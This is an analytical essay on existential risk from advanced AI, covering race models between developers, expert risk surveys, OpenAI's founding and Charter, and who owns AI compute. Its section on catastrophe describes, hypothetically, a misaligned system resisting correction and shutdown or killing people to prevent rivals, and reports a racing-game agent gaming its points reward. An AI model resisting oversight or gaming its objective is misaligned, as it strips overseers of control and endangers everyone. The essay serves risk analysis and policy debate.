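# A few developers of dangerous AI: the existential risk argument and the case for international limits

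## The argument in steps and what it assumes

A small number of companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most are American, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and some are Chinese. They are usually called frontier developers, a term for companies or state projects that can train models at or near the highest capability of the day. Several openly aim to build superintelligence, AI that substantially outperforms humans at all cognitive tasks. Some researchers, executives and campaigners argue that this work carries an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Many of them add that governments could contain the risk by agreement, because so few developers can create it.

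Concern about dangerous AI predates the companies now developing it. According to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), the computer scientist I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines and leave human intelligence far behind. The concern became a public issue in 2023. That March, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asked AI labs to pause "giant AI experiments", and two months later hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement that listed extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. By July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request that the US government support international work on tools for pacing AI, which means deliberately limiting how fast the most capable AI advances without stopping it.

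### Six claims

The case for limiting who may build such systems runs through six claims.

1. Highly capable general AI could cause an irreversible catastrophe.
2. The harm would fall on everyone, including people who had no say in building it.
3. Only a few actors can build such AI now.
4. Competition makes each of them take more risk than it would take alone.
5. Because the builders and their chip suppliers are few, an agreement can cover them.
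6. The agreement holds only if the number of builders stays small or falls to zero.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains nearly the whole chain of argument. It is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, motivated by the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

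Claims 1 to 3 are about facts. Anyone can test claim 3 today by counting chips, money and released models. Claim 1 is a forecast about systems that do not exist yet, so its evidence is reasoning, the misbehaviour of weaker systems and expert judgement. Claim 2 combines a forecast that a catastrophe on this scale would cross borders with the present fact that the companies decide what to train and almost nobody else has a say.

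Claim 4 is about incentives. Scher and colleagues describe the developers' situation as a collective action problem, in which all might be safer if all slowed down, but a developer that slows down alone mostly loses its place to a rival. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* describe the same problem from inside the industry, writing that each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They are well placed to know, but this is also a convenient belief for a company's staff, since it excuses the company from stopping.

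Claims 5 and 6 are policy claims about how states and firms would behave under a treaty nobody has signed. Scher and colleagues think verification (parties checking that others keep an agreement) is practical because frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain. They are much less sure that a partial agreement would last. By their estimate, if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, somebody else might catch up in a couple of years. These are rough guesses, but they are the reason claim 6 is on the list.

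The claims can fail separately, and the conclusion depends on which one fails. Suppose a new training method let any university with a few racks of ordinary computers build a frontier model. Claim 3 would be false, but the danger in claims 1 and 2 would remain and probably grow, since many more people could make the fatal mistake. A treaty between Washington, Beijing and half a dozen companies would miss most of the builders, and inspectors would have no short list of chip factories to watch. Governments would have to fall back on defences such as better software security and faster vaccine development. If claim 1 failed instead, the treaty would still be feasible, but governments would have little reason to sign it.

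The claims about danger and competition also do not lead everyone to favor an agreement. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, took the risk of misaligned AI seriously in June 2024 and recommended that the United States race harder. He argued that a healthy lead would let the leader "cash in" some of its head start on safety work at the critical moment, and then oversee an international regime from a position of strength. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) responds by pointing to the record of the Trump administration, which has announced a pursuit of "global AI dominance" and shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would be aligned. This seems the right point to challenge, because a lead improves safety only if the leader is willing to give up some of it for safety work, and under claim 4 the leader is under pressure not to.

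### How capable AI could end in catastrophe

Misuse is the simplest route. AI could make it much easier for a small group to design a biological weapon or cripple infrastructure with cyberattacks. Scher and colleagues think such events could be worse than anything on record, but that humanity would probably survive them.

They worry more about misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. A model's behaviour comes from an automated training process that adjusts hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers, called weights, rather than from code that engineers write line by line. Nobody can inspect the result and say with certainty why the model made a choice or how it would act in circumstances unlike its training. In a toy example from Brookings, developers trained an agent to score as many points as possible in a computer racing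 game, assuming that this meant winning the race. The agent instead learned to go round in circles collecting points.

The fear is about a system that can plan and act in the world better than people can. Such a system would usually get further with any goal if it had more resources and no operator could switch it off, so even a slightly wrong goal could lead it to resist correction. Scher and colleagues see two ways this could end in extinction. The AI might kill people on purpose, for instance to prevent them from building a competitor, or people might die as a side effect of whatever it was optimising. Claim 1 calls the outcome "irreversible" because there would be no second attempt in either case.

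Recursive self-improvement is AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. It does no harm by itself, but it leaves less time to find faults. A fault that engineers might have found over ten years of gradual progress could appear within months in a far more capable system. In July 2025 Brookings said there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of an ordinary technician. That judgement looks much less convincing now. In April 2026, SiliconANGLE reported, Anthropic revealed that its model Claude had completed an AI research experiment with minimal human input, though as of September no lab had announced a working version of the full loop.

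Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, borrows a longer list of causes, which adds competitive races and organisational failures such as leaks, accidents and suppressed warnings. These two mostly make the other causes more likely, by putting a dangerous system into use sooner or with fewer checks.

The argument is about future models rather than those now on sale. The 2026 International AI Safety Report judged today's systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), and sceptics doubt that future systems will be different enough to change that.

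### Three dangers called "concentration"

People can object to AI development being concentrated among a few developers for quite different reasons, and addressing one complaint can make another worse.

One complaint is that a few people are taking a risk on behalf of eight billion others who never agreed to it. Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, had this in mind when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His post had over 150 million views, according to Fortune (2026). The complaint does not depend on competition, because a single developer with no rivals would still be taking the risk.

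Another complaint is that several developers are racing, and each cuts corners because of the others. Merging them into one would remove this problem. ControlAI's *Extinction from AI* argues that no human would win the race anyway, because nobody can currently control a superintelligence, whoever builds it first.

The remaining complaint is that a company's leadership or a government could use AI to dominate everyone else permanently. This assumes that control works and the AI does exactly as it is told. Permanent rule of that kind would count as an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. Aschenbrenner feared it too, in the form of enduring totalitarian rule. Forecasters have estimated the risk of democratic backsliding, which is less severe but could plausibly lead to permanent domination. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June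 2026, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight largest democracies would slide into authoritarianism by 2040 if AI progress was rapid.

Claim 6 looks harder to defend when these are considered together. Keeping the number of builders small makes a race easier to stop, but it also makes lasting power easier to acquire. A single worldwide project would end the race, but the gamble would continue and the project's managers would have more power than any developer has now. A ban on everyone would deal with both the gamble and the race, though it would need an enforcer strong enough to search the world's data centres.

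### What experts estimate

The best-known current estimate comes from one person, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Replying to Coxon's post in September 2026, he agreed that AI "could kill all humans" and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as also saying that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and is "not clearly on track" to get one. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) notes that he was talking about future systems and called the risk from current ones low.

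The most cited survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), is older. In the fall of 2023 it asked 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", with each respondent randomly assigned one of three questions.

| Event whose probability the respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Mean |
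|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

In the middle row, the median probability of extinction through losing control of AI is twice the median for extinction from AI advances of any kind. It cannot logically be higher, because losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction. Naming a mechanism seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine. Individual answers also varied widely. Kauk reports that the middle 90% of replies to the broadest question ranged from 0% to 70%.

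There are other reasons not to rely on the survey's exact figures. Only 15% of the people contacted took part. Experts in AI are not necessarily experts in forecasting, and the same respondents expected AI to need about 22 years to prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals. Less than three years later, Shantanu Jain of OpenAI, commenting on *Pacing the Frontier*, wrote of AI "making frontier math breakthroughs". Misjudging the speed of progress does not make the respondents wrong about the danger, but it does mean they answered with a different picture of the technology in mind.

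The answers depend as much on who is asked as on how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that when the organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience a similar question beforehand, the median answer was about 50%. The audience had chosen to spend an evening on the subject. Grace and colleagues found a weaker version of this pattern, in which researchers who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates. The survey does not show whether studying the risk makes people worry or worried people are more likely to study it.

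The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel is more recent and more careful about its conditions. It estimated the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI remains a capable assistant, and at 10% if AI matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030. If progress is that rapid, the median estimate for 2050 was 5%. Hubinger's estimate is well above the panel's, since he gives a chance of more than 10% to a far worse event in a shorter time.

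Kauk asked 241 language models the broadest of the 2023 questions. Their median answer was 10%, and their answers varied far less than those of the human researchers. This agreement is probably not independent support for the human estimates, because the models learned from text that includes the published polls.

There are no past superintelligences from which to calculate a frequency. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose own figure is 10% to 20%, told CNN that anybody who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". The estimates therefore cannot establish whether the risk is 1% or 30%, but they do show that many informed people, including some who build the systems, do not regard it as negligible. Critics suspect the insiders of hype, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that Hubinger's post came weeks before Anthropic's expected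 stock market listing. The suspicion is fair in general, but it fits this case poorly, because telling future shareholders that the company has no plan for controlling its main product is unlikely to attract them.

The argument does not depend on a precise figure. Scher and colleagues call a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable and observe that the nuclear industry, among others, takes strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. If that comparison is sound, a reader who puts the risk at 1% should still want strong measures. Whether those measures should include a limit on AI developers depends on its drawbacks. Scher and colleagues concede that the drawbacks of their proposed limit would be considerable, since it would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up the American lead and opening some paths to authoritarian rule.

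## A model of racing developers and the founding of OpenAI

Claim 4 holds that competition makes each developer take more risk than it would take alone. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns this claim into a small mathematical model, which makes its assumptions explicit. OpenAI's founding two years later is a good case for applying the model, because emails disclosed in a lawsuit show what the founders thought of their main rival.

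### How the race works

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability c is drawn at random, independently of the others', with every value between 0 and µ equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of the other teams' safety levels.

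The number µ sets how much skill matters compared with recklessness. Precautions can change a team's score by at most 1. If µ is 10, a team that takes no precautions will still usually lose to a more skilled one. If µ is 0.1, a team that takes no precautions will beat any fully careful rival, however skilled.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards the rival. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, and a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A team that expected a rival to use AI to rule the world would have an enmity close to 1, even if it didn't dislike the rival.

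Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. They calculate it for three levels of information. In the formulas below, x is a team's own capability and Δ is the leader's lead over the runner-up.

| What teams know | Safety of the winner (never above 1) | Probability of disaster | Formula for disaster holds while |
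|---|---|---|---|
| No information: nobody's capability, not even their own | µ / (en) | 1 − µ / (en) | µ < en |
| Private information: only their own capability | x / (en − e + 1) | 1 − nµ / ((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) | µ < en − e + 1 |
| Public information: everyone's capability | Δ / e | 1 − µ / (e(n + 1)) | µ < e |

In the public case, suppose the leader chooses safety s. The runner-up can still win by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ, and its AI will then work with about that probability. If it lets the leader win instead, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). It therefore holds back as long as s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. A leader that chose a higher s would lose the race.

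With no information, a team that cuts safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the cut also adds ε of risk in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss are equal when s = µ/(en).

### Two teams and five teams

With full enmity (e = 1), capabilities between 0 and 1 (µ = 1), and all information public, the leader's safety level equals its lead. If the lead is 0.2, the leader sets its safety level at 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. If it chose 0.5 instead, the runner-up could win with a level just under 0.3, and would prefer a roughly 30% chance of success to losing, which it values at zero.

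On average, n random draws divide the range from 0 to 1 into n + 1 equal parts, so the expected lead is 1/(n + 1), or 1/3 for two teams and 1/6 for five. The expected risk is therefore 2/3 for two teams and 5/6 for five, matching the formula for public information. The other values in this table come from the other formulas, with µ = 1 throughout.

| Teams and enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
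|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In the model, a disaster is more likely when there are more teams and when there is more enmity between them. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is just behind, has a specific reason to take risks.

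The percentages shouldn't be taken as forecasts, since nobody knows the real values of µ and e, but their pattern is more useful. With full enmity and public information, going from two teams to three adds about eight percentage points of risk, while going from five to six adds little more than two, so the first few extra teams do most of the harm. For claim 6, this suggests that shutting down one of six developers would do little about the race, whereas a single remaining team would have no rival.

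Public information is usually riskier than private information, but it can be safer when enmity and µ are both low, as in the bottom half of the table. Extra teams can also lower the risk. With private information, only weak teams take risks, and the more teams there are, the less likely it is that the winner is weak. If skill matters enough, this outweighs the extra competition. At e = 0.5 and µ = 5, the formulas give a risk of 3.0% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Armstrong and colleagues give little weight to this as a policy, which would require splitting up the teams and making them forget what they knew about each other.

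The model also gives some support to Aschenbrenner's argument for a healthy lead, because a leader that fully believes in the disaster uses its whole lead to take precautions.

### What the model leaves out

In the model, a disaster harms every team equally, and nobody can sue the team that caused it. Liability would make the winning team more careful about accidents that courts and companies would survive, but it could do little to prevent extinction.

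The model also has no regulator. If one required every team to meet the same safety level, every score would fall by the same amount and the most capable team would still win. If that level were s = 1, the risk would be zero. This is the simplest form of the case for common rules. It assumes that an inspector can measure s, which nobody yet knows how to do for a system more capable than its inspectors.

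The model also omits shared safety research. It assumes that precautions always slow a developer by the same amount. In reality, one developer can publish a method that reduces the slowdown, and all the others can then be safer without falling behind.

The model's most serious omission is probably repeated play. Teams choose once, so they cannot reward restraint or punish racing. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that adjust their speed continuously while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. When the more advanced firm goes beyond what is safe, both firms face a risk of disaster that would end their profits. If the risk is low, they race. If it is high, racing forever is not an equilibrium, and the firms can restrain themselves without government intervention. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible. A belief in serious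 danger can therefore weaken the race, provided both firms share it.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes restraint harder, which seems to contradict the 2013 result. But in the 2013 model each team chooses only once, so it can use information about a rival only to decide how much risk to take. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep watching each other and can check that a rival has really slowed down. Any lasting agreement between developers would be closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model, so the 2013 paper is a poor argument against transparency.

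Experiments on how people behave in such races are scarce. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up 338 participants, who chose in each round between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half. Unsafe moves also paid more immediately, but they raised the player's own risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted fewer unsafe moves when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no difference. In an exploratory analysis, the clearest pattern was that players were more likely to choose the unsafe move after their opponent had. Falling behind also seemed to make unsafe moves more likely, but that effect was weaker and depended on the statistical model. Players put only themselves at risk, so the experiment doesn't show how people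 treat a danger they impose on others.

Recent economic models mostly agree that the number of developers matters. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI). As the number of firms grows, more of the industry's resources go into speed. Above a certain number, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda, quoted in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

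*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies a similar race, which starts with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

| Who sets the pace | Length of the race | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 15 months | 81% |
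| One common rule for all labs | 69 months | 6% |

These figures are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that three labs would race at the assumed intensity. Gan also calculates how much a month's delay would have to reduce the accumulated danger before a lab accepted it. The threshold is 0.25 percentage points under a common rule and 8.3 for a racing lab. Of that 8.3, half a point arises because each lab counts only a third of the danger it adds, and 7.5 points come from the chance of beating the others to a commercial prize. On these assumptions, a developer's wish to win adds far more to the pressure to race than its indifference to other people's losses does.

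### Danger without rivalry

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes how a group can do something harmful without the rivalry that drives a race, even if all its members want only the common good. This can happen when any member can act alone. Each honestly estimates whether the action would do more good than harm, but some estimates are too favourable, and the member with the most favourable one decides whether the group acts. For example, many people could have released rabbits in Australia in the mid-nineteenth century. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who thought a few could do little harm, released some.

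If each of N people has a probability p of wrongly judging a harmful action to be good, and their errors are independent, the probability that at least one of them acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is 16%, for example, the probability that at least one of four people acts is about 50%.

For AI developers, the action might be training a much more capable model or releasing one. The decision then falls to whichever company thinks the danger is smallest. Removing all enmity between the companies would end the race but would not solve this problem.

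Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position share their evidence, demand a higher standard of proof from themselves, or accept a group decision such as a majority vote. In a similar case they mention, American microbiologists agreed in 1974 to stop recombinant DNA research until they could discuss its safety, and they kept to the agreement until the Asilomar conference of February 1975 produced guidelines. This is an encouraging precedent for developers who want to slow down together, although the microbiologists had much less money at stake.

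The obvious objection is that much progress has come from people who ignored the majority. Daniel Ellsberg would probably have lost a vote among his colleagues on leaking the Pentagon Papers. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, takes that side. Bostrom and colleagues answer that their advice fits best where nothing else already discourages people from acting alone. That seems true of the AI industry, where being first brings investment and fame. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, another reply, adds that people often wrongly assume the curse applies to every kind of agent, when someone who knows about it can correct for it. The curse can also work in reverse, since a single state can block a treaty that needs every signature.

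The same formula gives the combined risk from several developers. If each of five developers independently has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the probability that all five avoid it is 0.98⁵, or about 90.4%. The probability of at least one catastrophe is therefore about 9.6%.

That calculation is wrong if the developers' failures are correlated, which they could easily be. The leading companies use similar methods and hire from one another, so the same blind spot could affect all of them. If either all five fail or none does, the total risk is 2%. If no two could fail together, it is 10%. Otherwise the total risk falls between these figures, and independence puts it near the top of the range.

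Correlation has its own risks, however, because a flaw that every developer shares would leave nobody with a sound system to help contain the damage. Similar technology may also make the race worse. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that premature release becomes more likely as firms' technologies grow more alike. They also find that some firms may wait to learn from a rival's mistakes.

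Each developer's 2% risk also changes when others join. Three independent developers at 2% each create a total risk of 5.9%. If two more enter and the added pressure raises everyone's risk to 3%, the total becomes 14.1%.

### OpenAI against Google

In May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the startup accelerator Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google owned DeepMind, the London laboratory led by Demis Hassabis. Altman's plan that June was to "create the first general AI and use it for individual empowerment", according to trial exhibits collected by Tech Emails.

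That December, OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a non-profit that would serve humanity as a whole, free from the need to make money. Its backers had committed $1 billion, and it would encourage its researchers to publish their work. According to the announcement, AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the press release with that phrase ending "as is possible safely".

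The private emails show something very close to full enmity. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be "really bad news" if DeepMind won. In 2017 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, told Musk that he too was concerned that Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship". Sutskever also worried that the structure Musk wanted for OpenAI could give Musk the same kind of power. This fear of permanent domination, described in the previous section, helped to create another competitor.

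The race shaped OpenAI's finances almost from the start. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) quotes Musk asking for a funding figure much larger than $100 million "to avoid sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending". In 2019 OpenAI set up a company that could offer investors a limited return, saying it would need billions of dollars for computing and staff.

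As early as January 2016, Sutskever wrote that it would make sense for OpenAI to be less open as AI came closer, and Musk agreed. In Gan's model, full openness would end the race, because no lab could get ahead if all of them published every capability finding immediately. One lab publishing some of its work would not end it, and Gan notes that foreign rivals could use the findings too.

The motives fit the 2013 model closely. It is harder to tell whether safety fell as a result, because the evidence consists mostly of statements. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reports that the word "safely" had disappeared from the mission statement by the time OpenAI restructured as a for-profit business. But a company's wording can change without its precautions changing, and vice versa.

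The history also shows a weakness in the model, which treats enmity and the number of teams as separate quantities. In practice, distrust led to new teams, starting with OpenAI, whose founders distrusted Google. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that a group of former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021. Musk, who had left OpenAI, signed an open letter asking for a pause in spring 2023 and started xAI that same year. If people who fear the leading developer keep founding competitors, the model understates the effect of enmity.

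### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI tried to address the problem in its 2018 Charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI was concerned that the last stage of development could become a race without time for precautions. It promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

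This remedy makes sense in the model. A runner-up that keeps such a promise removes itself from the race, so the leader no longer has to cut its precautions to stay ahead of it. But OpenAI alone decides whether a rival is safety-conscious and how close it is to building AGI. A company founded out of distrust of the leader is unlikely to decide that the leader qualifies. The Charter also commits OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge, on the grounds that policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough, so OpenAI is supposed to keep racing until it steps aside.

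*OpenAI's Planning for AGI and beyond*, from 2023, still cited the clause as evidence that the company's incentives were sound. By April 2026, OpenAI had a new statement of how it would operate, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). This statement no longer mentions stepping aside, according to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*. Euronews (2026) adds that OpenAI now asks society to contend with "each successive level of AI capability". The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, so the promise has not been formally withdrawn, but it would be unwise to rely on it.

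Musk tried to hold OpenAI to its origins in court, accusing Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of turning a charity into a business. He lost on 18 May 2026. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the nine jurors took two hours to find that he had sued too late, and that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted their advisory verdict. The jurors did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026). The case therefore produced no ruling on whether a developer's founding promises bind it, though it did give historians a useful set of emails. Musk said he would appeal. Four weeks after the verdict, a federal judge also dismissed xAI's separate suit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets, according to The Straits Times'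 *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026).

### Does a careful newcomer help?

Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic, disputes the charge that each new company makes the race worse. He argues that a careful developer at the frontier can start a "race to the top" by showing that safety and commercial success are compatible, because customers, staff and regulators will then expect the same from its rivals. There is some evidence for this. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, and within eight months OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published similar frameworks.

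A model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues offers some support too. In it, a firm that can convincingly commit to moving slowly and investing in safety causes its competitors to slow down as well. The researchers also think a cautious public project could help. But a private company that needs new investors every year may find it difficult to make such a commitment credible.

The counterargument is that a newcomer has to keep up with the frontier before anyone will copy it. To do so, it raises billions, trains its own large models and gives the existing companies one more rival. Anthropic's early history illustrates the difficulty. It had a version of Claude in 2022 and chose not to release it, partly to avoid speeding up the field. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November anyway, and Anthropic released Claude the following March.

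Gan's model gives less reason to expect rivals to follow a lab that slows down. If one lab slows down a little, its rivals do too only if the commercial prize is large enough compared with what each surviving lab would be worth without it. The prize has to be more than three times that amount with three labs, and more than eight times with four. Otherwise, the rivals speed up. If one lab slows down a lot, the others also slow down in the main version of the model, but by less, and the industry gains much less safety than it would if the same rule applied to every lab.

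Both sides may be right about different precautions. Publishing a safety policy barely slows a company down, so rivals can do the same without losing their place. Delaying a powerful model for six months slows it much more, and rivals seem much less likely to follow that example. Amodei himself called in September 2026 for all frontier developers to slow down, and Fudenberg and Koh note that Altman, Hassabis and Musk soon voiced support. All four lead competing developers, and none had managed to bring about such a slowdown by example.

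## Counting the developers: who has the chips and the money

Claim 3 is that only a few actors can build highly capable general AI now. In the 2013 race model, the first few extra teams caused most of the harm, so it matters whether "a few" means three, five or twenty. The number depends on which firms one counts. OpenAI, for example, trains some of the most capable models in the world but owns hardly any of the chips it uses and relies on other companies to manufacture them.

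### Five groups of firms

Developers get compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, from specialised chips. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). Other firms, such as Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron, make equipment for other steps. TSMC in Taiwan uses ASML's machines to make logic chips, which do the calculating. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron then make the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to the logic, and TSMC joins the two in one package.

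TSMC builds these chips to other firms' designs. According to Bruegel's *Stack battles* (2026), Nvidia's designs account for about half of the AI chips installed worldwide and as much as two thirds of their computing capacity.

| Group | Main firms | How many |
|---|---|---|
| Makers of the most advanced lithography machines | ASML | 1 |
| Manufacturers of chips and their memory | TSMC, SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron; in China, SMIC and CXMT | 4, plus 2 Chinese firms with older technology |
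| Chip designers | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei | 5 with the large majority of capacity |
| Chip owners | Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Oracle | 5 with 71% of capacity, and dozens of smaller ones |
| Developers | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs, SpaceXAI | 5 with the most compute, plus several in China |

Google is in three of these groups, because it designs chips, owns more of them than anyone else and trains frontier models.

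### What the five leading developers use

Most figures on who has how much come from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry. To add up different chips, it counts them in H100-equivalents. One unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip that began shipping in 2022, so a newer Google chip that performs 2.3 times as many operations per second counts as 2.3 units. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025. They cover research, training and inference (running a trained model).

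| Developer | Median estimate, H100-equivalents | 90% range | Whose chips it mainly uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | its own |

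OpenAI's figure is the best supported. The company disclosed that its data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimated the number of chips from these power figures by assuming a mix of Nvidia models. It then checked the estimate by dividing OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud bill of $16 billion by plausible rental prices, which gave a broadly similar result.

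The other estimates need more guesswork. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) explains that Anthropic's figure draws on an internal OpenAI memo, which put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts. A rival's memo is not an ideal source, but one Amazon campus in Indiana has about 500,000 H100-equivalents for Anthropic, which makes the total believable. DeepMind's share is hard to estimate because Google divides its chips among cloud customers, its own advertising and search systems, and DeepMind. The table shows that each of the five developers had the equivalent of at least half a million H100s, but these estimates are too uncertain to establish whether OpenAI or DeepMind had more compute.

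### Who owns the chips and where they are

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It infers chip sales from company earnings and analysts' reports, then assigns the chips to buyers. Rented chips are counted under the company that owns them, not the one that uses them. The data miss some owners and are less reliable for the years before 2023, but the five companies' share is so large that they would still own most of the compute if the estimate were moderately wrong.

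Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owns around five million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total. All Chinese companies together own just over 5%. Much of the rest belongs to smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius, and some belongs to firms and research institutes that buy their own chips.

Chips are not always located in their owner's country, since an American company can build a data centre in Malaysia. Epoch AI works out where chips are from customs records and estimates of domestic production. This method works because nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the computing power shipped since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China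 makes itself. In the first half of 2026 the American share was 78%. China's share is higher by number of chips, at about 18%, but many of its chips are weaker models.

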